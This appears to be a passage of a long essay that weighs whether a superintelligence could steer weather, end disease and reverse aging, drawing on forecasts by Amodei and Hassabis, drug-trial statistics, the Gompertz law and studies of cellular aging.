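Stormfury's problem affects every attempt to change the weather. *Can We Control the Weather?* (ThatsMaths, 2022) points out that there is only one atmosphere, so nobody who disturbs it can know what it would have done otherwise.

Researchers usually try to measure the effect of seeding by comparing many seeded clouds with many similar unseeded ones. The Arizona Daily Star quotes Karen Howard, who directed the GAO study, as saying that the cost of finding such pairs is one reason the evidence is so poor. If seeding adds 10% to the snow from a storm, and the standard deviation of natural snowfall is as large as its average, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs roughly 16 × (1/0.1)² storms in each group, or 1,600 seeded and 1,600 unseeded.

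Hoffman's team suggest comparing each treated storm with a forecast of what it would have done untreated. If the forecasts explained three quarters of the natural variation, 400 storms in each group would be enough. With better forecasts, a superintelligence could therefore prove its success sooner than people could, but it would still have to wait for the storms. The Atlantic produces about seven hurricanes a year, so a trial that needed 100 would take about 14 years. Good records matter too, and in 2026 the GAO found that some American operators report their seeding inconsistently or not at all, according to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*.

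People blame weather experiments for disasters without waiting for proof. In October 1947, a crew from an American research project seeded a hurricane with dry ice as it was heading out to sea. The storm turned round and struck Georgia, and many people blamed the experiment. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist behind the project, readily believed that the seeding had turned the storm. Later analysis suggested that it had begun to turn before the crew arrived.

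### Whose weather?

Even with better evidence, people would still disagree about what the weather should be. In an example from Hoffman's team, the people of New Orleans would want an approaching hurricane gone, while farmers in the Midwest might need its rain. Such disputes began with cloud seeding itself. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* reports that people living downwind of early rainmakers sued over rain they thought had been stolen from them.

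A single government could use aerosols to cool the planet without other governments' agreement. According to the Taipei Times (2009), the policy analyst David Victor imagined a lone "Greenfinger", a self-appointed protector of the planet who pays for the cooling with a private fortune. A country that wanted a warmer Arctic for its shipping would object, and so might one whose monsoon failed the next year, whether or not the aerosols were to blame.

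Steering a storm would sharpen these disputes, because the planner would know in advance who stood to lose. Hoffman's team had to decide what each place was worth before it could protect Florida in the simulation of Andrew. It gave every point in a city a relative value of 10,000, spread those values over the surrounding area, and gave the remaining land a value of 1. A real controller would need similar values for every place a storm might go, and people living on land valued at 1 would have reason to question who set them.

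## Could it end disease?

Disease offers better precedents than the weather, because doctors have already wiped out one human disease and can cure many others. How much those successes prove depends on what "ending disease" means. It could mean at least four things:

- eradicating a pathogen, so that nobody anywhere catches it again
- preventing a condition whose cause remains, as vitamin C prevents scurvy
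- curing people who already have a condition
- removing all illness, including diseases that do not exist yet

No known law of nature forbids any of these, but the existence proofs are for single diseases.

Smallpox is the best example of eradication. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine against it in 1796, and a worldwide campaign eliminated it in the 1970s. The virus was an unusually easy target. It infected only people, so it could not survive in animals and return. Its rash made cases easy to find, one vaccine protected people for years, and the virus changed too slowly to escape it. Few other pathogens have all these weaknesses. Influenza, for example, also lives in birds and changes from year to year.

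CAR-T therapy is a good example of a cure, and Amodei credits it with largely curing some types of leukaemia. Doctors take immune cells called T cells from the patient's blood and add a gene for a receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer cells. They grow the altered cells and return them to the patient, where they multiply and kill cells that carry the protein. The most common version also kills healthy immune cells called B cells, which carry the same protein, but people can live without these if they receive antibodies. Nobody can live without lungs or a liver, so the method is much harder to use against tumours in those organs. CAR-T shows that medicine can cure some advanced cancers, but it doesn't show that every cancer has a protein that can be targeted without killing healthy cells the patient needs.

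Biologists know of no animal that is free of disease, so there is no known example to prove that all illness can be eliminated. Whether it can be is an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether aging counts as an illness.

### What Amodei and Hassabis expect

Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He mostly extends existing trends to decide what that would include. Medicine made enormous advances against infections in the 20th century, and researchers can quickly adapt mRNA vaccines, which give cells the instructions for making a harmless piece of a pathogen. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections.

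Amodei points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. That trend alone would not produce the reductions of 95% or more that he forecasts in deaths and new cases. At that pace, the death rate would drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% drop would take about 148 years. Part of the fall also came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research can't speed up, and falling deaths don't show that new cases are falling as fast. The forecast therefore depends on new kinds of treatment. Amodei is most excited about drugs that would stop tumours at a very early stage. He also expects AI to make it practical to tailor treatment to the genome of each patient's cancer, which today takes a lot of expert time. He thinks cancer will probably be the hardest disease to eliminate completely, because it is so varied and adaptable.

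He expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR to cure most of it in living people. Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may take the longest to cure, since a treatment would have to reach so many of them. He thinks fairly simple measures could prevent Alzheimer's disease once researchers use better instruments to find its cause, but that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He expects heart disease, diabetes and obesity to be easier. Deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, and drugs called GLP-1 agonists work well against the other two. He also expects cures for most mental illness, though he says he is no expert in psychiatric disease and is less sure about conditions in which parts of the brain developed differently from the start.

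In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Demis Hassabis says that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. When the interviewer asked about an end to all disease, he replied that it was "within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so", according to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*. He was more tentative in an April 2025 post, which ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces, writing that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease". In October 2026 he told Mint, in *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he saw no insurmountable obstacle to curing cancer, only "hard things, but not impossible things".

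Seeing no obstacle to a cure is a reason to call it possible, but not to expect it within ten years. Faster design would also save less time than Hassabis suggests, because testing takes up most of the ten years needed to develop a drug.

### Which obstacles would yield to intelligence?

Bacteria, viruses and tumours evolve, so a drug that works this year may fail later. Amodei thinks hospital bacteria, which keep evolving resistance to many drugs at once, could prevent complete success against infections. But resistance arises by chance, so doctors can make it less likely by attacking in several ways at once. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and one cell in ten million resists a given drug. About 100 cells will survive the treatment and can regrow the tumour. If doctors add a second drug that works in an unrelated way, and one cell in ten million resists that too, only one cell in 10¹⁴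 will resist both. The chance that the tumour contains such a cell is about 1 in 100,000.

Doctors already use this principle against HIV, which quickly becomes resistant to a single drug but rarely to a well-chosen combination. The calculation is wrong if one mutation defeats both drugs, and the treatment fails if patients cannot tolerate the drugs together. Finding combinations that avoid these problems depends largely on knowledge and design, so a superintelligence should be good at it.

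New diseases would keep appearing even if a superintelligence cured every present one. Viruses cross from animals to people, and every child carries a few dozen new mutations, which occasionally cause genetic disease. Ending disease would therefore take continual work, and epidemics would require a fast response. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, 100 cases would become about 100 million in two months. A vaccine that took two months would come too late unless someone had noticed the outbreak early and slowed it by other means. A superintelligence could design tests that detect unknown viruses in sewage, for example, but people would have to install them before the outbreak began.

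Damage is harder to repair when it destroys information. A surgeon can replace a worn heart valve because any good valve will do. But neuroscientists think the brain stores memories largely in the connections between neurons, which form a unique pattern in each person. The regrown neurons that Bostrom imagines might let an Alzheimer's patient learn and remember again, but they would not restore the memory of a wedding day if only the old connections stored it. As with an erased bit, that information has spread into the random motion of countless molecules, and no doctor could collect it. Intelligence could help recover a memory only if traces of it survive, perhaps in neurons that are damaged but still alive. Preventing Alzheimer's is therefore a much more plausible goal than fully restoring someone in its late stages.

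Treatments also have to reach people. A cheap and very effective measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet measles still kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly young children in places with weak health services. Amodei is less confident about distributing treatments than about inventing them. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

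Some inventions would make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would take far less effort than treating every infection, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry malaria would make it unnecessary to find patients. Better planning helps too. Health workers have nearly eradicated guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, without a vaccine or drug, mainly by persuading people to filter their water and keep infected limbs out of water sources. But a superintelligence with excellent plans might still be unable to reopen clinics in a war zone or persuade people to accept a treatment they distrust.

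### Does biology have enough data?

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the success of language models is a poor guide to what AI could do in medicine. Those models learned from billions of examples of real text, and biology has no similar collection of data. A superintelligence would need detailed measurements from people of many ages, genetic backgrounds and states of health, which papers can't replace and privacy laws would make hard to collect. In a comment, the post's author guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of the data they would need to cure aging, but does not explain the figure.

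The post also raises the problem of slow feedback. People can judge a paragraph or a picture at once, so developers could correct their models quickly, but a drug's effects on the body may take years or decades to appear.

Many biologists have objected to Amodei's view, saying that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. He replies that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that ran its own experiments and invented new ways to measure living things. He agrees that data is scarce, but he thinks the main shortage is of clear data, because thousands of other processes go on around the one a biologist wants to study. Better instruments could separate them.

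Amodei convincingly answers the claim that missing data would stop a superintelligence altogether. The history of medicine contradicts the post author's further claim that an AI cannot solve a problem it cannot model accurately. Jenner did not know what a virus was, but he noticed that people who caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, seemed not to get smallpox, and he tested whether cowpox protected them.

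His reply is less convincing about speed, because an AI that runs its own experiments still has to wait for the results. One commenter on the post suggests trillions of tiny experiments on chips, along with tests on small animals such as zebrafish, some of which develop cancer within two to four weeks. These would produce data quickly, but many treatments that work in animals fail in people, so someone would still have to check the results in patients. The commenter also proposes tiny machines that would remove cancer cells, which would also have to be invented and tested.

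The commenter also suggests simulating the body from its atoms upwards. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms, and a simulation that follows individual atoms has to advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. If each step takes 1,000 operations per atom, simulating one cell for one day takes roughly 9 × 10³⁶ operations. At the efficiency of present chips, a computer using a gigawatt would need about 140 million years. The commenter accepts that this takes far too much computation today, and suggests using simpler models for larger structures, as weather forecasters do. But researchers can trust a simpler model only after comparing it with measurements of real cells and tissues, so simulation could replace many experiments but not all of them.

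### How many drugs pass their trials?

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures, which it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
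| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the three shares gives a success rate of 6 or 7% before FDA review. *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026), from the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, puts the share of drugs that go from first trial to approval at about 10%. The trials take roughly two to seven years in total, not counting the gaps between them.

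Because so many drugs fail, researchers may have to test many candidates to find one that treats a disease. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, they would have to start trials of about 41 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. About 29 of these would reach phase 2, and nine or ten would reach phase 3, where each needs hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers could run the trials at the same time for a common disease. A disease that affects only 500 people worldwide would not have enough patients, even with the smaller trials regulators allow for rare diseases.

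If better design raised each drug's chance to 50%, five candidates would be enough. Raising that chance may be the most useful thing a superintelligence could do for drug development. Two thirds of the drugs that enter Phase 2 fail there, often because researchers were wrong about what drives the disease, and a better understanding of the disease would prevent many of those failures. Each trial would still take as long, but far fewer would be needed.

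### How drugs designed with AI are doing

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. At least two earlier candidates have failed, one in phase 1 and another in phase 2a, an early part of phase 2.

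Rentosertib has a better claim to the label because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the trial had 71 patients and that side effects were about as common with the placebo as with the drug. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

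This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that the drug works. The trial divided patients among three dosing schedules and a placebo, with about 18 in each group, so few that chance could strongly affect the results. Its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, lists safety and tolerability as the main aim. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, and the disease progresses over years.

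In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial that will compare its AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) with a placebo in about 320 patients. Each patient will be treated for 52 weeks, so the results cannot arrive before July 2027. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company had already saved time in China by planning to skip the later part of phase 2. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov says he hopes to show that the drug changes the course of the disease. That would be a real advance for patients, though still a long way from a cure. The company's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, describes AI drug discovery as still "looking for its first big win".

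Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis heads, is at an earlier stage. Its *Partnerships* page gives its mission as "to solve all disease". It planned to start its first trials in 2025, then postponed them to the end of 2026, according to Salkunrakentaja. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported in 2026 that nobody had yet taken any of its drugs. In November, when Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, Hassabis still described its first programmes as moving "towards clinical trials".

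The company reports that its software predicts how drug molecules fit proteins more than twice as accurately as AlphaFold 3 in the hardest cases, but The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated this. Even a perfect prediction of the fit would not show how blocking the protein affects a patient. These systems are also much narrower than a superintelligence, so their record so far is better evidence about how long drug testing takes than about how many diseases are curable.

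### Why large effects shorten trials

Amodei accepts that trials are slow but blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

The statistics support him. Suppose half of all untreated patients die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate to 45%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug lowers it to 10%, the trial needs only about 17 in each group. Hospitals that enrol 50 patients a month would take more than five years to fill the larger trial, but less than a month to fill the smaller one. In both cases, researchers would then have to wait a year to see who survived.

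Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months. In the trial of Pfizer's vaccine, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial still needed more than 40,000 volunteers, because only a small share of people caught the disease in any few months. It also benefited from a widespread epidemic, generous public funding and years of earlier work on mRNA. Moderna settled the design of its own vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so design was not the slow part. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the vaccines after about two months. To do that, they would have had to accept less evidence, and being better at designing vaccines would not settle how much risk to accept.

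Small trials also show little about side effects. If none of 17 treated patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 16%. A person with a deadly cancer might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person taking a drug to prevent disease probably would not. Even if none of 3,000 patients had the side effect, its rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would harm 100,000 people if 100 million took it.

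Amodei estimates that an effective drug could get through testing in about a year, and that a few such attempts would fit into his five to ten years. This is plausible for infections and fast-growing cancers, where doctors soon see whether a treatment works. Alzheimer's disease is much slower, and changes in the brain begin 15 years or more before symptoms. If a drug prevented the disease only when started that early, a trial could take 15 years to show fewer cases, however well it worked. Researchers could finish sooner by measuring an early sign of the disease, but they would first need to know that changing the sign prevents the illness. Some existing drugs clear much of the amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's patients, from the brain, yet they slow decline only modestly.

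## Could it reverse aging?

Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease all become much more common with age. A superintelligence could treat them one at a time, or it could try to treat the aging that makes all of them more likely. Treating aging would lengthen life far more. Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that an adult's risk of dying rises roughly exponentially with age, so a person cured of one disease in old age would still face a high and growing risk of dying from another.

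### Eight years for every halving

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's yearly risk of death rises exponentially with age. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years. This is the Gompertz law. If the risk at age 30 is h, the risk at age x is

risk(x) = h × 2<sup>(x − 30)/8</sup>

With h at 0.07%, the formula gives 2.2% at age 70 and 5.3% at 80. It fits less well below 30, when accidents cause many deaths, and above about 80, when the rise slows.

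An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If medicine halved that risk at every adult age, a 68-year-old would face the risk that a 60-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Halving the risk again would add another eight years. Even removing 90% of today's risk at every age would add only about 27 years in total.

Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States. Removing a fifth of the risk of death at every age offsets 0.32 of a doubling in that risk, which adds 2.6 years of life. Full life tables, which use the actual share of cancer deaths at each age, give about three years. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old and would die of something else before long. The people whom cancer would have killed would gain about 15 years each on average, so a cure would still be a great benefit to patients, but it would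 not come close to doubling the human lifespan. Scientific American's *Immortality* makes the similar point that people would still die from accidents, violence and the biological processes of aging even if medicine eliminated every aging-related cause of death that doctors now write on death certificates.

The table applies the formula to people who reach 30 with a yearly risk of 0.07%.

| Change from age 30 onwards | Average age at death |
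|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| A fifth of the risk disappears (roughly, no cancer) | 82 |
| Half of the risk disappears | 87 |
| 90% of the risk disappears | 106 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 114 |
| Risk doubles every 26 years | 149 |
| Risk doubles every 100 years | 320 |
| Risk never rises | about 1,460 |

Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of about 150 years depends on changing aging itself. If the risk of death kept doubling with every eight years of age, medicine would have to cut that risk to less than 1/400 of its present level at every age to reach such a lifespan.

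The last row is essentially Bostrom's calculation. He notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of 0.05% to 0.08%, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If the risk stayed at 0.07% for life, the average remaining lifespan would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. At that rate, about one person in 15 would die each century, and half would be dead within 1,000 years. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents.

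The constant risk of death is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on stopping aging completely. If the risk doubled just once a century, the average age at death would fall from about 1,460 to 320. Bostrom also considers a case in which aging remains untreated and superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40.

### Does physics require aging?

The second law of thermodynamics does not prevent a living body from repairing itself, because the law only rules out a fall in the total entropy of an isolated system. A body takes in food and gives off heat and waste, so the entropy of its surroundings can rise while it repairs itself. Some scientists have nevertheless traced aging to the second law. Bownds (2018) quotes a commentary in which a biologist named Wagner calls the decline of cells a well-known consequence of it.

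The amount of entropy is not a serious obstacle either. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat. At body temperature, that heat carries away as much entropy each second as erasing about 3 × 10²² bits would produce, and all the DNA in the body holds only a few times that many bits. Most of this entropy comes from ordinary metabolism, and real cells use far more energy on a repair than the thermodynamic minimum. Still, the body has plenty of energy for repairs, and its difficulty is in finding and correcting the damage.

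The physicist Peter Hoffmann accepts that the body is an open system but still thinks aging is unavoidable. In *Physics Makes Aging Inevitable* (Nautilus, 2016), he argues that molecular collisions constantly damage cells, and that the body's systems depend on one another, so a fault in one causes faults in others, including those that carry out repairs. He thinks better repair could lengthen life, but that it would take a very long time to develop and would still eventually fail.

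This shows why repair is difficult, but random damage does not have to accumulate. A city's water pipes burst at random, yet the network can last indefinitely if engineers replace pipes as fast as they fail. People whose bodies were repaired this way would always face some chance of a disaster too large to repair. If that chance stayed the same every year, they would still die eventually, but they would not age.

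Wear and tear also doesn't explain why biologically similar animals have such different lifespans, according to a short essay published by Edge. The essay says thermodynamics doesn't make aging inevitable and attributes it instead to evolution, which favours early reproduction over long survival. A mutation that does its harm at 80 hardly affects how many children a person has, so natural selection does little to remove it.

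### Sluggish cells or cancerous ones

The evolutionary explanation leaves room for medicine to correct what natural selection has neglected. The biologists Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that animals would age even if natural selection were perfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. A healthy body needs cells that are vigorous, meaning that they work well, and cooperative, meaning that they spend effort on the body's needs instead of their own growth.
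2. Cells suffer random damage and pass it on when they divide. Most of it is harmful, and most of it reduces either vigour or cooperation but not both.
3. If cells do not compete with each other, nothing removes the sluggish ones, so they accumulate.
4. If cells do compete, vigorous cells replace sluggish ones. But a cell that stops cooperating saves effort and outgrows its neighbours, so competition also spreads cancer.

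For a body with a constant number of cells, they express this in two equations. In slightly simplified notation, the average vigour v and average cooperation c change in each step of time by

Δv = (α/F) × cov(v, f) − m<sub>v</sub>

Δc = (α/F) × cov(c, f) − m<sub>c</sub>

Here α is the share of cells that compete, f is how well a cell competes, and F is the average of f. The last terms, m<sub>v</sub> and m<sub>c</sub>, are the losses from new damage. The covariance, cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Competition can make up for lost vigour because vigorous cells compete better, but it adds to the loss of cooperation because cooperative cells compete worse. If α is zero, no cells compete and only the losses from damage remain.

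Nelson and Masel ran a simulation in which one cell in 1,000 lost its vigour at each step and one in 100,000 became cancerous. Without competition between cells, half would be faulty after roughly 690 steps. A little competition kept more cells healthy at first, but cancerous cells took over later. When the researchers switched off cancer-causing damage, competition preserved a healthy population indefinitely. When they switched off the loss of vigour instead, cancer stayed rare as long as cells did not compete. Requiring two faults to disable a cell delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

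*Cancer as a disease of old age* reports that flies age early when researchers disrupt competition between cells and live longer when they enhance it. These results fit one part of the argument, that competition clears out poor cells. They also suggest that the natural level of competition does not always maximize lifespan.

Several scientists wrote letters in reply to Nelson and Masel. In one, Josh Mitteldorf, who builds mathematical models of aging, and the biologist Gregory Fahy questioned their conclusion. Nelson and Masel answered that aging was still inevitable. In a blog post, *In the press this week*, Mitteldorf (2017) objects that mutations in body cells contribute little to human aging, and that the proof does not show how long the decline must take. He mentions Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that he says is 80,000 years old. Pando is a weak counterexample because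 its trunks die and new ones replace them, so it is more like a population than a single body. But he is right that the proof leaves the timing open. Nelson and Masel themselves say that their model does not give the size of the decline, and that defences against cancer might slow aging to a negligible rate.

Kang Hao Cheong and colleagues proposed a way to avoid aging based on Parrondo's paradox, a result in game theory in which a player wins by alternating between two losing strategies. Cells might similarly do better by alternating between competition and cooperation. Nelson and Masel rejected this in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo’s paradox* (2018). *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* used a fuller model and found that alternation could lengthen life and delay cancer, but not that it could abolish aging.

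### Does the argument apply to medicine?

Fight Aging!'s *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition* quotes the researchers as saying that stopping aging "can't be done by natural selection or by anything else". Their model does not support the claim about "anything else", because every new cell in it descends from a cell already in the body. The model does not include cells added by a doctor.

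It is easy to see what would happen if a doctor did. Suppose cells do not compete, a share μ of the healthy ones goes wrong at each step, and doctors replace a share ρ of all cells, chosen at random, with undamaged ones. The healthy share then settles at

ρ / (ρ + μ)

If replacement is ten times as fast as damage, the share of healthy cells stays at 91%. In a real body, doctors would also have to find any tumour that grew faster than they replaced cells. The calculation shows that the proof no longer holds once fresh cells can come from outside, but not that this would be practical.

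Nelson and Masel come close to saying this. They explain that the thymus, where some immune cells mature, can use competition to remove cells that are both sluggish and prone to cancer, because better-preserved cells keep arriving from the bone marrow. This eventually fails because the marrow's own stem cells deteriorate or run out. Bone marrow transplants already replace the stem cells that make blood. A hospital could freeze a person's cells in youth for later use, or grow new ones from a single cell after checking its DNA. The 2017 result may still matter for medical repair, because any treatment that boosts cell growth could run into the trade-off with cancer. *Is Immortality Possible or Is Aging Inevitable?*, an article from a group that campaigns for longer lives, is therefore too dismissive in saying that the result makes no difference to the prospects for such repair. But no known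 law requires a body to age if someone keeps repairing it from outside.

### What long-lived animals show

Some animals may already live without aging. The best-studied is Hydra, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long. Scientists watched hundreds for almost ten years and found a constant, very low death rate, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forever Young*. Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues (2015), in *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra*, found that fertility stayed constant too. A University of Waikato blog reports that, at the observed rates, 5% of a group would still be alive after 494 to 3,376 years. The longer figure implies a yearly risk of death of about 0.09%, close to the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes for people. Ten years of observation is too short to rule out a decline that begins after a century.

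Hydra stays young by constantly making new cells and shedding old ones. It has a simple net of nerves but no brain, so it loses little by replacing its nerve cells.

Some larger animals live for centuries, but they are not evidence that an animal can live without aging. *Is Immortality Possible or Is Aging Inevitable?* lists a clam that reached 507 years, Greenland sharks at about 400 and a rockfish at 205. Nelson and Masel cite field data showing that turtles, once a favourite example of animals that do not age, do decline with age. The closest match to a person is probably the bowhead whale, which is warm-blooded and has a large brain. Researchers have estimated that one lived for more than 200 years. Mammalian tissue can therefore last that long, though nobody has tested how well a 200-year-old whale remembers or learns.

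The renewal of the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, is in some ways more impressive. This chain of cells stretches back billions of years, yet a baby starts life young even though it grows from cells that are decades old. Living cells can therefore begin again from a youthful state. Hoffmann replies that keeping an egg's DNA reasonably intact is much easier than maintaining a complex adult. He adds that the jellyfish known as immortal, which can turn back into a juvenile form, loses its adult body in the process. The germ line also depends on discarding failures, and many eggs, sperm and embryos never become a person. Its renewal therefore doesn't show that an old body can become young while remaining the same individual.

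The difference between replacing cells and repairing them matters most in the brain. A patient could have every blood cell replaced without losing any memories or personality, but new neurons would not restore memories stored in the connections between the old ones. A treatment for the brain would therefore mostly have to repair existing cells, and no animal is known to have kept a complex brain youthful indefinitely.

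There is some reason for hope. Many people reach 100 with clear minds, and neurons replace most of their molecules over time, so a memory does not depend on keeping the same atoms. Lorenzo Magrassi and colleagues showed in 2013 that mouse neurons transplanted into rat brains could live about twice as long as the donor mice normally did, so the neurons had no built-in time limit matching the mouse's lifespan. The experiment doesn't show that neurons would last for centuries, or that the memories they held would survive.

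### Making old cells young

Laboratory experiments have shown that some aspects of aging can be reversed in cells. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, and chemical marks on the DNA, called epigenetic marks, help determine which genes are active. These marks change with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found that four proteins could turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell, a process that also erases many of the age-related marks. But the cell also loses its specialized function, so a heart made of such cells would stop beating. In living mice, these cells can form tumours.

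Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, in which they switch the proteins on briefly or leave one out, hoping that cells will become younger without losing their identity. In 2016 a team at the Salk Institute in California switched on all four for two days a week in mice with a disease that causes premature aging, and the mice lived about 30% longer. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used only OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, leaving out c-MYC because it can promote cancer. The treatment restored some vision to old mice and to mice with a condition like glaucoma.

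*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, says that reprogramming has extended the remaining lifespan of aged animals. The best-known example comes from the company Rejuvenate Bio, whose researchers gave the three genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The median remaining life rose from 8.9 weeks to 18.5, an increase of 109%, but total lifespan measured from birth was only about 7% longer. The result is still interesting because the treatment started so late, but other laboratories would need to repeat it with more mice.

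In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that a specialised language model had redesigned the reprogramming proteins SOX2 and KLF4. In human cells in a dish, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming to more than 50 times the level produced by the natural proteins. These were the companies' own results, and they measured how readily cells moved towards the stem-cell state. Nobody had shown that the new proteins made an animal younger, and pushing cells harder towards that state could also make them more likely to lose their identity.

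The first human trial of partial reprogramming is under way. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the FDA had cleared Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair cofounded, to test its gene therapy ER-100 in people. In June, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient. The therapy carries the three genes into eyes damaged by glaucoma or by NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, though doctors will also measure vision. The website Live in the Future puts the first results between late 2026 and early 2027. It lists two other well-funded companies, Altos Labs and NewLimit, as not yet in human trials. Retro has a drug in trials, but the drug helps cells clear out waste rather than reprogramming them.

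Better sight in these patients would be important evidence that doctors can reverse damage in old human nerve cells, but it would not show that the method works throughout the body. The eye is small, enclosed and easy to examine, whereas a treatment for the whole body would have to reach trillions of cells without turning even a few into tumours.

Much depends on what aging consists of. Sinclair says his research suggests that aging comes largely from lost epigenetic information rather than irreversible damage. If he is right, one kind of treatment might reverse much of it. But reprogramming does not correct mutations in DNA, and it has no obvious way to mend stiffened proteins between cells. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* describes two rival frameworks that both treat aging as several connected processes. Under SENS, a programme associated with Aubrey de Grey, doctors would repair each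 type of accumulated damage. The "hallmarks" approach identifies and classifies the processes behind aging to give researchers targets for treatment. If several processes can each kill an old person, fixing one would add only a few years, as curing cancer would. A superintelligence would have to find treatments for most of them and make sure they worked together.

Nobody has a complete method for reversing human aging, so the claim that a superintelligence could do it remains open. Some parts of the claim have better support, since old cells can produce youthful ones and doctors can replace some tissues.

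### Do slowing gains in life expectancy matter?

Amodei also argued in 2024 that doubling life expectancy again would be "on trend", because it rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But most of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood and early adulthood. Saving a two-year-old can add more than 70 years of life, and a country where almost every child survives cannot repeat that gain. Amodei acknowledges that slowing aging would need different methods, so the historical trend is weak evidence of whether those methods will work.

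In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues analyzed death records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that survival to age 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men.

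One definition of radical life extension is a gain of at least 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year. Under the Gompertz law, sustaining that gain would require death rates at every adult age to fall by about 2.6% a year. Faster progress against individual diseases could achieve this for a while, but each further eight years of life expectancy would require halving death rates again.

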